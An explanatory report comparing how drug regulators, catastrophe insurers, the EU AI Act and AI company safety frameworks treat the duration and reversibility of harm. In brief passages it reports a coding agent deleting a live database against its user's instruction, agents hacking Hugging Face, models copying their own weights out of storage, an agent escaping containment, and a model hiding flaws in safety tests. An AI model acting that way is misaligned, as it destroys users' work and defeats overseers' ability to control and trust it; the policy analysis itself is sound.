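The US label for vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug, warns that 30% or more of patients may lose part of their field of vision. Stopping the drug does not restore their sight. Eke and colleagues described the first cases of lasting visual loss in 1997, although doctors in Britain had prescribed vigabatrin since 1989. The loss usually begins at the edges of vision, so many patients do not notice it.

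The FDA still approved vigabatrin in 2009 for adults whose seizures had resisted several other drugs and for babies with infantile spasms, a form of epilepsy that often leads to lasting developmental disability. In a British trial published in 2004, the spasms had stopped after two weeks in 54% of babies on vigabatrin and 73% of those on hormone treatment. However, some babies cannot take hormones or do not respond to them. Their families have to choose between two possible permanent harms, and a rule against irreversible harm would not help them choose.

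The FDA initially allowed only registered doctors and pharmacies to supply the drug. Its label recommends vision tests every three months, which may help doctors stop treatment before vision loss gets worse but cannot restore lost sight. The label also advises doctors to stop treatment if a baby has not clearly improved within two to four weeks, or an adult within three months. This limits how long patients who do not benefit are exposed to the risk of permanent vision loss.

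A regulator can reverse its decision on a drug even when the drug causes permanent harm, as the case of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, shows. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In February 2005 its makers suspended sales after two patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that kills many patients and leaves most survivors disabled. Yousry and colleagues (2006) then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials, confirmed three cases of PML, and estimated the risk at one in 1,000 over about 18 months of treatment.

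In the main trial, 17% of patients on natalizumab had a sustained worsening of disability within two years, compared with 29% on placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated, that is 120 fewer whose disability worsened, against roughly one case of PML. The FDA allowed the drug back on the market in June 2006 under a programme that registered every patient and required doctors to watch for signs of infection.

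Later patients benefited from what researchers learned after the drug's return. A common virus causes PML, and by 2012 doctors could test patients for antibodies to the virus. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) counted 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients and found that the risk varied greatly.

| Patients | Cases of PML per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No antibodies to the virus | 0.09 or fewer |
| All treated patients | 2.1 |
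| Antibodies, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and 25 to 48 months of treatment | 11.1 |

The overall risk was about twice the 2006 estimate, partly because PML becomes more likely with longer treatment. But doctors could now direct the patients at highest risk to other drugs. Researchers learned this from the drug's restricted return, which also caused more deaths and permanent disabilities.

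### When a harm can happen only once

Drug regulators can accept some irreversible injuries because they can learn from the first patients and protect later ones. This requires many similar cases. If n people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, regulators can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n, or one in 1,000 for 3,000 people.

For a harm to a whole society, such as the permanent loss of free elections, each year provides only one observation. The same calculation would require about 300 years without the event to show that its annual probability was below 1%. Researchers could instead observe 100 countries for three years, but only if the countries faced similar and independent risks. A new technology could change the risk from one year to the next, or affect every country at once.

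Follow-up is also easier for a drug than for harm to a society. Medicine can still be slow to notice permanent harm, and the first reports of visual loss from vigabatrin came eight years after the drug arrived in Britain. But the doctors who found the problem could compare patients with people who had never taken the drug, and the harm had not damaged their own ability to investigate. A society that loses free elections may also lose the independent courts and newspapers that would document what happened.

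Engineering tests can replace some long-term follow-up. FDA says that for certain implants, the best long-term evidence comes from tests that simulate many years of use and continue until the device fails. Engineers can similarly test parts of an AI system or a power grid under extreme conditions. But they cannot test an entire society until it fails, so their tests may miss harms that depend on how people behave.

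Withdrawing a product can limit the total harm because patients start treatment at different times. Suppose a drug will permanently injure one user in 1,000, and regulators stop sales after 10,000 people have taken it. About ten people are injured, but the next million avoid the risk. Withdrawal doesn't help when a single event injures a whole society, because no one is left to protect. A gradual release, such as a hosted trial of an AI model, can provide some of this protection if the harm appears among the first users.

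Medicine also relies on consent. One person with multiple sclerosis can decide that better mobility is worth a one-in-1,000 risk of PML, and another can refuse the treatment. No individual can opt out of a harm to the whole society, so some people's willingness to accept the risk is a weaker justification for imposing it on everyone.

The EMA's list of inherently serious conditions is easier to apply to such harms than its case counts, because a review can begin before there are enough reports for statistical analysis. A government could likewise list early warning signs in advance, such as officials ignoring a court ruling on an election, and investigate the first occurrence of any of them.

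## Catastrophe insurance

Hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters are too rare for insurers to judge their likelihood from past claims. To set prices, insurers use computer models that simulate thousands of possible years and add up the insured damage in each. The results are in money, so how long a harm lasts affects them only if it changes the cost.

### Exceedance curves and return periods

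The main output of a catastrophe model is an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that losses in a year will reach or exceed each amount. Suppose a model of one coastal town produces four kinds of year:

| Insured loss in the year | Probability of this loss | Probability of at least this loss | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | | |
| $10 million | 6% | 10% | 10 years |
| $50 million | 3% | 4% | 25 years |
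| $200 million | 1% | 1% | 100 years |

The third column is the exceedance curve. The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability, so $200 million is the town's "100-year loss". The name can mislead, because such losses do not occur at regular intervals. If each year is independent, the town has a 26% chance of at least one such loss in the next 30 years.

Sly and Ma (2013) explain in *Modeling Fundamentals* that the average annual loss is the mean of all these outcomes, which makes it the same quantity as expected harm. For the town it is (0.06 × 10) + (0.03 × 50) + (0.01 × 200), or $4.1 million. An insurer has to charge more than that to cover its expenses and the capital it holds for bad years.

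Verisk, a risk-modelling company, distinguishes two versions of the curve. One counts only the costliest event in each year, and the other adds up the losses from all of that year's events. Two storms that each cause $50 million in losses in the same year count as $50 million on the first curve and $100 million on the second.

Both versions, like expected harm, count a temporary loss the same as a permanent one of equal cost. Real curves have the same limitation. AIR Worldwide's *Taking A Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* put the world's average annual insured loss at $59 billion and its 100-year loss at $206 billion, in figures from 2012. These totals do not show how much of the damage was repairable, and they omit anything uninsured, such as a wild species.

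Insurers measure losses in money because they pay claims in money, but the same mathematics works for other measures, such as duration. A modeller could draw a curve for the number of days a city goes without power and read from it the yearly probability of an outage lasting at least 10 days, or at least 100.

### What counts as one event

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. A catastrophe reinsurance contract typically pays only when an insurer's losses from a single event exceed a set amount, so the contract has to specify when one event ends and another begins. An hours clause does this with a time limit, such as 168 hours (seven days).

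Suppose a flood causes $40 million of claims in its first week and $30 million in its second, and the reinsurer pays for losses above $50 million per event. If the flood is one event, the reinsurer pays $20 million. If the hours clause splits it into two, the reinsurer pays nothing.

The COVID-19 pandemic raised the question of whether an hours clause also limits how long a harm may last. The insurer Covéa had paid businesses that had to close, and claimed about £69.3 million from its reinsurer, UnipolSai, according to the legal database CaseMine. UnipolSai argued that the clause covered only losses within a 168-hour period, although the closures had lasted for months. CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds* reports that arbitrators in a parallel case had accepted this reading against another insurer, Markel, which left Markel's covered losses too small to trigger any payment.

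The High Court rejected UnipolSai's argument, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the award to Covéa. It held that a loss occurs once, however long it continues. According to the law firm Stewarts, the judges called UnipolSai's approach "artificial". If a closed restaurant chain lost £1 million a day for 100 days, £7 million of the loss would count under UnipolSai's reading and all £100 million under the court's.

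Simmons & Simmons' *Covid Business Interruption Disputes* (2025) explains that these clauses concern the duration of the catastrophe, not of the individual losses. They therefore measure how long the cause lasts. If a chemical spill lasted an hour and left a river toxic for five years, the measured duration would be one hour.

### Cover for lost time

Business interruption insurance, which replaces income that a company loses while it cannot operate, deals with the duration of harm more directly. It usually has a waiting period, during which the insurer pays nothing, and an indemnity period, after which payments stop.

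Suppose an outage costs a company $1 million a day for 120 days. Its cover starts after 10 days and lasts for 90. The insurer pays $90 million, and the company bears the other $30 million, for the first 10 days and the last 20. The same policy would treat other outages as follows:

| Length of outage | Total loss | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
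| 100 days | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million |
| 120 days | $120 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| 400 days | $400 million | $90 million | $310 million |

The insurer pays the same $90 million whether a company reopens after 100 days or never reopens, so both cases would look the same on a curve of insured losses. A regulator who relied on such a curve would miss the most lasting harms.

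An owner choosing an indemnity period is also judging how reversible a loss would be. Buying 90 days of cover is a bet that the company can recover within about that time. A longer period costs more, but it does not make a permanent loss reversible.

### Claims that arrive decades later

When harm is latent, an insurer may have closed its accounts long before anyone falls ill. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two ways for liability policies to handle this problem. An occurrence policy covers incidents that happen while it is in force, even if the claim comes decades later. A claims-made policy covers only claims made while it is in force or during an agreed extension.

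If a worker breathes in asbestos in 1975 and falls ill in 2010, an occurrence policy that his employer held in 1975 covers the claim. A claims-made policy covers it only if the employer still has one in 2010. Claims-made cover makes an insurer's costs easier to predict, but it leaves the victim with nothing if the employer has gone out of business.

International treaties on nuclear accidents set time limits on claims. Under the original Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, the right to compensation generally ended ten years after the accident. Protocols adopted in 1997 and 2004 extended the limit to 30 years for death and personal injury, but kept it at ten years for most other damage. The 2004 protocol did not take effect until 2022, partly because insurers were reluctant to cover the later claims.

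These limits depend on latency, not on duration or reversibility. Someone permanently injured by radiation on the day of the accident can claim at once, but someone who develops cancer 35 years later generally cannot claim, even if the cancer is fatal.

### Why people may not insure what they cannot replace

In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) ask how much insurance a rational person would buy for something irreplaceable, meaning that the market offers nothing she considers equivalent. Their examples include family snapshots, a pet, good health and the life of a child.

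Insurance moves money from the future in which a thing survives to the future in which it is lost. If premiums equal expected payments, a rational buyer buys coverage until an extra dollar would be equally useful to her in both futures. If a woman's $20,000 car were stolen, she would be $20,000 poorer and each extra dollar would be more useful to her, so she insures the car in full. Losing a child would hurt her far more, but it might not make an extra dollar more useful, and could even make it less useful, because she could no longer spend it on the child.

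One of Cook and Graham's formulas shows how far apart the value of a thing and the demand for insurance can be. Suppose a woman has $100,000 and a violin that her father built, which nobody else would buy. If W is her money, her satisfaction is ln(2W) while she has the violin and ln(W) if she loses it. Then:

- She would pay up to $50,000 to save the violin from certain destruction, because ln(2 × 50,000) = ln(100,000).
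- If she lost it, she would need another $100,000 to be as satisfied as before, because ln(200,000) = ln(2 × 100,000).
- She would buy no insurance, even at a fair price, because an extra dollar adds 1/W to her satisfaction whether or not she has the violin.
- She would pay about $690 for each percentage point by which someone could reduce the risk of losing it.

The last figure implies that the violin is worth about $69,000 when she decides how much to spend on prevention. Anyone who looked only at her insurance would think the violin was worth nothing. Cook and Graham show that fairly priced insurance reveals the value of preventing the loss of a replaceable good, but understates that value for irreplaceable goods that people would pay more to save if they were richer. They think most irreplaceable goods are of this kind.

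Cook and Graham put a money value on irreplaceable goods, so the argument does not depend on incommensurability. It also does not justify unlimited spending on prevention. In the example, $69,000 is less than the $100,000 that would fully compensate the owner. Cook and Graham conclude that companies would spend too much on safety if courts awarded full compensation for irreplaceable losses.

The model also assumes that losses strike different people at different times, so that people who have not suffered a loss can compensate those who have. A permanent harm to a whole society would violate this assumption. Even people who wanted insurance against it might find nobody able to pay their claims.

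### How insurers treat AI

Many insurance policies do not mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for damage by an AI system without having charged for the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such "silent" cover. For example, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a company's cyber or property policy may cover the income it loses when an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupts its supplies.

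Insurers have begun to exclude these risks. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect company directors. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for US insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). By August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

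Other insurers see a business opportunity. Trout and colleagues describe new policies that cover AI errors, data leaks and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. But the market has no common standard. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that policies which do not mention AI could lead to disputes over claims.

Insurers also worry about accumulation, in which one fault produces thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could affect many policyholders. In November 2026, the broker Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). The Bank of England is considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Rees, 2026, *Bank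 of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

For now, insurers limit accumulation mainly by excluding large failures of model providers and keeping payment limits low. Trout and colleagues want them to develop formal AI scenarios with estimates of the 100-year or 250-year loss, as insurers have done for cyberattacks. They also want contracts to define a single AI loss more clearly. If one bad dataset causes 5,000 chatbots to give the same wrong advice over six months, an hours clause does little to determine whether that is one loss or 5,000. A contract could instead specify that losses from the same dataset count as one.

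The standard exclusions depend on whether generative AI caused the harm, and their published descriptions contain no test of duration or reversibility. The exclusions therefore treat a rash that clears in a week the same as permanent blindness. Duration can still affect a payment through the waiting and indemnity periods of an ordinary business interruption policy.

Reversibility is more relevant when an insurer decides whether to offer cover. Trout and colleagues suggest asking companies for evidence that they can roll an AI system back to an earlier version. They describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after its user told it to make no changes. A company with good backups could recover from such an incident, so an insurer might charge it less. But rolling back the software would not help customers if an agent had already leaked their private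 records.

### Whether insurers could set limits on AI risk

Insurance could limit AI risk without any official choosing an acceptable probability of harm. A law could require AI developers to carry insurance, and insurers would then refuse to cover those whose systems they considered too dangerous. Insurers unintentionally had a similar effect when they withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some airlines and construction projects that needed the cover stopped until governments intervened.

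Trout argues that insurers can be effective regulators of catastrophic risk because they lose money when they misjudge it. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges safer ones less. In the pollution studies he reviews, insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, although cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful. He proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they jointly own, so that each has a reason to watch the others. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund his article.

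Critics whom Trout cites reply that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and have helped clients hide information to avoid liability. His case studies also suggest that insurers price disasters fairly well when they know what kind to expect, but that they did not foresee September 11 or the long pandemic closures. Trout points out that governments did not foresee these events either. This is a fair defence of insurers' foresight, but the way they pay is a bigger problem when harm is irreversible.

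Suppose a developer has a policy with a $50 million limit, and its system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster. The insurer's expected payment is $50,000 a year whether the disaster would do $50 million of repairable damage or $50 billion of permanent damage. The premium therefore gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the worse outcome.

Higher limits would reduce this problem. For US nuclear accidents, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible beyond that. But higher limits work only while somebody can pay and money can make up for the loss. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, but suggest that insuring smaller disasters with related causes may still help control the risk. For example, an insurer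 that paid for damage caused by an AI agent that escaped for a week would have a reason to demand better containment from every developer it covers. This is a good argument if smaller disasters come first and share the causes of the permanent one.

Liability insurance also covers only harm for which someone can sue. Trout and colleagues note that insurers have no interest in diffuse harms to society because nobody can sue over them. An insurer would have little reason to charge more to insure an AI system that gradually weakened a country's free press, even if the damage were permanent.

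Insurance is better suited to limiting AI harms that people can repair or compensate for than irreversible harms. A government could require developers to insure against the first kind and set its own limit on the probability of irreversible harms. Insurers could help enforce that limit, for example by refusing to renew a developer's policy until independent testers confirm that its systems meet it.

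## AI laws and company frameworks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition does not include duration or reversibility, but more specific rules under the Act do, and AI companies and human-rights bodies have their own rules. These rules mostly help people decide which risks to examine, how soon to report an incident, or when an AI agent should stop and ask for permission. They rarely affect how much risk a company may accept.

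### Adding high-risk uses to the AI Act

Many of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants. The European Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within an area already listed there, such as employment, and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the existing uses.

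Article 7(2) gives the Commission eleven criteria for this comparison. They include how widely people use the system, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether those people can opt out. Another is how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome with the technical solutions available, but the list does not include duration. Reversibility is a separate criterion with no fixed weight, as it is in the EU's screening rules for building projects.

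A further clause makes the criterion much less useful. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible", and the Commission can add a use only if it risks such harm. Suppose one AI system wrongly bars workers from booking shifts until a manager corrects the error the next day, and another puts their names on a blacklist that employers copy and keep for years. If both violate the workers' fundamental rights, the Commission cannot call either outcome easily reversible, so the criterion does little to distinguish them.

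The clause stops companies from arguing, for example, that a wrongful refusal of benefits is harmless because a clerk can change the record in a minute. Changing the record would not undo the three months a family might have spent without money for rent. Another criterion is whether existing law offers effective redress, but this excludes claims for damages, so the Commission cannot treat a use as safer merely because its victims could sue for compensation.

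### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident and depends on the harm:

| Harm | Must it be irreversible? | Report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
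| Death | No separate test | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | No | 15 days |
| Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | No | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | No | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

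A disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible to count as serious under this heading, and irreversibility also shortens the reporting deadline. A three-day power cut would not qualify even if it affected ten million people, because engineers can restore the supply. The provider would still have to report, within ten days, any death the power cut caused.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in 2025, shows how narrow the AI Act's irreversibility condition is. Under an EU cybersecurity law, power companies and other essential businesses must report severe disruption of their services whether or not it is reversible. If an AI fault caused the disruption, the AI provider would have to report it as an infrastructure incident under the AI Act only if it was irreversible. The OECD's definitions, which the guidance quotes, classify a disruption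 of critical infrastructure as an AI incident, and as a serious AI incident if it is serious and irreversible. The AI Act does not require reports of ordinary incidents, so the authorities responsible for AI may never learn of a large but reversible disruption.

Reversibility alone does not easily justify the order of the deadlines, since a death is at least as irreversible as the loss of a power station. A fast report cannot undo either harm, but it can help authorities protect other places that use the same system. That is a good reason for a short deadline when a fault could spread from one power grid to another. The same reason applies to a faulty diagnostic system that has killed one patient and is still running in forty hospitals, and to a reversible power cut, because the next one might last longer.

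### What the Commission means by "irreversible"

The AI Act does not define "irreversible". The European Commission's draft tells providers to consider whether the disruption involves:

- rebuilding physical infrastructure, or losing specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore
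- permanent damage to a key site, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace
- the loss of a satellite, which typically takes years to replace

Several of these examples involve things that people can replace only slowly. Suppose a faulty AI controller burns out a large transformer, and the manufacturer needs three years to deliver another. The city will eventually get full power back, but the guidance points towards calling the disruption irreversible. The classification depends on how well the operator has prepared, because the same damage would probably be reversible if the power company had a spare in a warehouse and could install it within two weeks.

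Counting a replacement as reversal makes sense for infrastructure, because residents need electricity, not a particular transformer. It makes less sense for records. If an AI system destroys the only register of who owns which land, officials can set up a new one within months, but they may never settle some ownership disputes. The guidance treats the transformer and the register alike. This causes few problems while the only consequence is a report. If a regulator used the same definition to decide how much risk to accept, the same limit would apply to a three-year delay and a permanent loss.

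The draft does not say how many months or years make a disruption irreversible. It also lists air contamination without a minimum duration, although wind can clear a gas leak within hours. Providers are supposed to consider these points, so none of them is automatically decisive.

A provider may not know within two days whether the damage can be repaired. If an AI system corrupts a hospital's records on Monday, technicians may need a week to test the backups. The European Commission advises the provider to submit an initial report anyway, which in this case would be due by Wednesday. So in practice, a provider should report a serious disruption that might be irreversible. This makes the reporting threshold less abrupt, but some reports will concern damage that turns out to be repairable.

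The definition of a serious incident requires irreversibility for infrastructure, but not for property, the environment or health. Providers judge whether property damage is serious by five factors: its permanence, its cost, the property's cultural value, the effect on people's livelihoods and any further damage it causes. For the environment, the draft borrows the factors in the EU's Environmental Crime Directive, which include both duration and reversibility. A health impairment can count whether it is temporary or permanent.

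### When the reporting duty begins

The guidance does not appear to be final yet. The consultation closed on November 7, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, has continued to list the guidance as a draft.

The start date has also moved from August 2026. Latvijas Banka states that the reporting duty will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which cover high-risk systems. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in another chapter, and the online edition of the Act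 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2, 2026 as its start date.

The later dates are more plausible because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a company can hardly have duties as the provider of a high-risk system before those rules apply. The amendment also changed who receives some reports. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, providers supervised exclusively by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must report directly to it.

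### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code from 2025, to show that they comply. A company that signs the code agrees to identify its model's "systemic risks", analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards or hold the model back if any risk is unacceptable.

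In the code, being "difficult or impossible to reverse" is one of six characteristics that can help show that a risk is systemic. The phrase covers lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right, as well as permanently irreversible changes. This criterion therefore combines duration and reversibility, and it has no fixed weight.

Every company that signs must examine four risks, whether or not their harm is reversible: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reversibility criterion could make a difference for other risks, such as environmental damage or a growing concentration of power. A company might decide to examine concentration of power because powerful groups rarely give up their position once they have secured it.

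The code requires a company to consider whether a harm is reversible only when it identifies the risk. The company then estimates the harm's probability and severity, and can plot them in a matrix as percentages and euros. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, normally by comparing the model with capability tiers. The code therefore lets a company accept a temporary harm and a permanent one on the same terms if their probability and cost in euros are equal.

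The code requires companies to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and lets them add other measures to their tiers. A company could therefore choose a wider margin for permanent harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. But the uncertainties that the margin must cover concern the model's abilities, the quality of the tests and the strength of the safeguards, not whether anyone could repair the damage.

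Some of the code's suggested safeguards would protect option value. For example, a company could widen access to a model gradually as it monitors how people use it, and could withhold the weights at first. This amounts to hosting a model before releasing it, but the code offers it as one example among several and does not require it for models that could do irreversible damage.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents match those in Article 73 for irreversible disruption, deaths and most other harms. The code also sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

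An incident can be resolved while its harm continues. The European Union's code requires corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", together with steps against related risks. Without the words "if possible", a company would have to send updates about a permanent injury forever. The required reports give the start and end dates of the incident but have no separate entry for how long the harm is likely to last. Adding one would prevent regulators who study these reports from mistaking the length of an incident for the duration of its harm, which they could easily do now.

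### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for severe harm from its models, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI fully tracks a type of capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

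A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately or if there is no feasible way to remedy it. "Instantaneous" therefore concerns latency, and "irremediable" concerns reversibility. Duration is not part of the test. The word "or" makes the criterion fairly broad, as these invented cases show:

| | Feasible remedy | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate harm** | Included: a cyberattack stops payments for three weeks and costs $300 billion | Included: a chemical attack kills 5,000 people |
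| **Slow harm** | Excluded: workers gradually lose skills, at a cost of $300 billion, but retraining could restore them | Included: a new chemical builds up in the sea and ruins $300 billion worth of fisheries over decades |

OpenAI's criterion is an entry condition, and irreversibility is one of two ways to meet it. Because the two are joined by "or", the criterion excludes only harm that is both slow and possible to remedy. If OpenAI had written "and" instead, only the chemical attack would qualify.

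Excluding harms that grow slowly and that people can repair is sensible, because a company can wait for evidence and respond later without losing much. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls this a good reason to leave such harms out. The commentary traces the criterion to Meta, whose framework OpenAI acknowledges as an influence.

The commentary's main objection is that people persuaded by mass manipulation may not want to reverse its effects, even if their society could in principle do so. Suppose chatbots slowly convince most voters that the courts are corrupt and that judges should obey the president. Newspapers could publish corrections, and a later parliament could restore the judges' independence, but the voters who would have to support these remedies now oppose them. A test of whether a remedy is feasible should therefore include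 whether anyone would still be willing to use it.

OpenAI also does not specify when staff should judge whether a remedy is feasible, which is a weakness because reversibility can change as a harm grows. Suppose hospitals gradually hand over diagnosis to AI systems. After three years they could still retrain their doctors, but after fifteen there may be nobody left to teach them. If staff judge after three years, they will exclude the harm while it is still easy to prevent. They could avoid this mistake by asking whether people would be likely to notice the harm and act while a remedy was still feasible.

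An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion among its risks. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. According to the LessWrong commentary, the only apparent technical explanation for this change is the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. The severity requirement is another possible explanation. The framework covers only risks that fit its definition of severe harm, and a stolen election may cause few deaths and little economic damage. Because a risk has to meet all five criteria, even the permanent loss of free elections could be excluded as insufficiently severe.

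In 2025, OpenAI made AI self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones, a tracked category, partly because it considered the risk "potentially irremediable". OpenAI considers whether harm can be remedied only when choosing which categories to track. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not require stronger proof when the harm would be irreparable.

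Some researchers would set thresholds for a wider range of slow harms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes thresholds in eight categories, including manipulation, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It argues that companies should aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and AI is changing fast. Much discrimination would not meet OpenAI's test, since each wrongful refusal of a loan does limited damage and a bank can correct it. But the total damage over millions of applicants and many years may be severe. The argument for including such harms is that otherwise nobody may add them up. OpenAI could fairly reply that its framework is only for the most extreme risks.

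### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code. The framework covers the four risks that the code requires every signatory to examine, which are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's formal risk management therefore includes manipulation again, without requiring it to pass the "instantaneous or irremediable" test.

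OpenAI treats manipulation less rigorously than the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of the others, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not published any capability tiers for it. The company believes monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing before release. Monitoring is reasonable for campaigns that staff can detect and stop, but it offers less protection against a slow change in public opinion, which may be hard to notice and harder to reverse.

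When OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers the "scale and probability of harm" and the strength of its safeguards, but does not mention duration or reversibility. The published document is a summary, so staff may discuss permanence in practice. However, an outsider could not cite the published rules to object that OpenAI had accepted a risk of permanent harm on the same terms as a risk of temporary harm.

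The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 18, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it gave no new criteria for choosing risks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework and rated a model as Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for structured safety arguments and a further framework still in preparation. The 2025 criterion therefore seems to remain in force.

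OpenAI could use the planned revision to apply reversibility after a risk has entered the framework as well as before. For example, it could require staff to explain in each safety argument which failures they could undo, how long this would take, and what evidence supports the estimate. Cleaning up a failed test in an isolated environment might take an hour, but OpenAI could never be certain of recovering stolen model weights, so an argument about theft would need stronger evidence.

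### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also base most of their thresholds on what models can do, but neither uses OpenAI's entry test. DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The third version, published in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own framework five months earlier. DeepMind's level depends on the scale of the expected harm, with no separate test of how long the changed beliefs last.

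When Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it included irreversibility in the description of one threat. The threat is that an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets might carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For example, a model that helps build safety tests could hide a flaw in them, and the company might then release a series of dangerous models that the tests had wrongly passed.

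This use of irreversibility is unusual because it refers to an increase in the probability of catastrophe. On the day of the sabotage, nobody has died and no property is damaged, so a threshold in deaths and dollars would not cover it unless analysts also estimated the later catastrophe. Anthropic's wording covers the risk earlier but is harder to apply. If engineers found the flaw in the safety tests after a month and repaired it before any release, the odds would return to roughly their earlier level. An evaluator would therefore have to judge both whether the model could hide the flaw and whether the company would find it in time.

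### Severity in human-rights assessments

Human-rights bodies included reversibility in their definition of severity long before AI companies wrote frameworks. Under the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should judge the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". Scale means how grave the impact is, and scope means how many people it affects. The UN's guide to the principles explains irremediable character as a limit on the ability to restore victims to a situation at least equivalent to their previous one.

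The principles therefore treat reversibility as part of severity, but they don't combine the characteristics into a score. According to the UN guide, an impact can be severe because of just one of them. Suppose a welfare agency's AI system delays payments to 40,000 people by a week. A second system wrongly labels parents as dangerous, and six children are adopted by other families before anyone finds the error. The company could not dismiss the second impact for affecting far fewer people, because those families cannot recover the years they lost.

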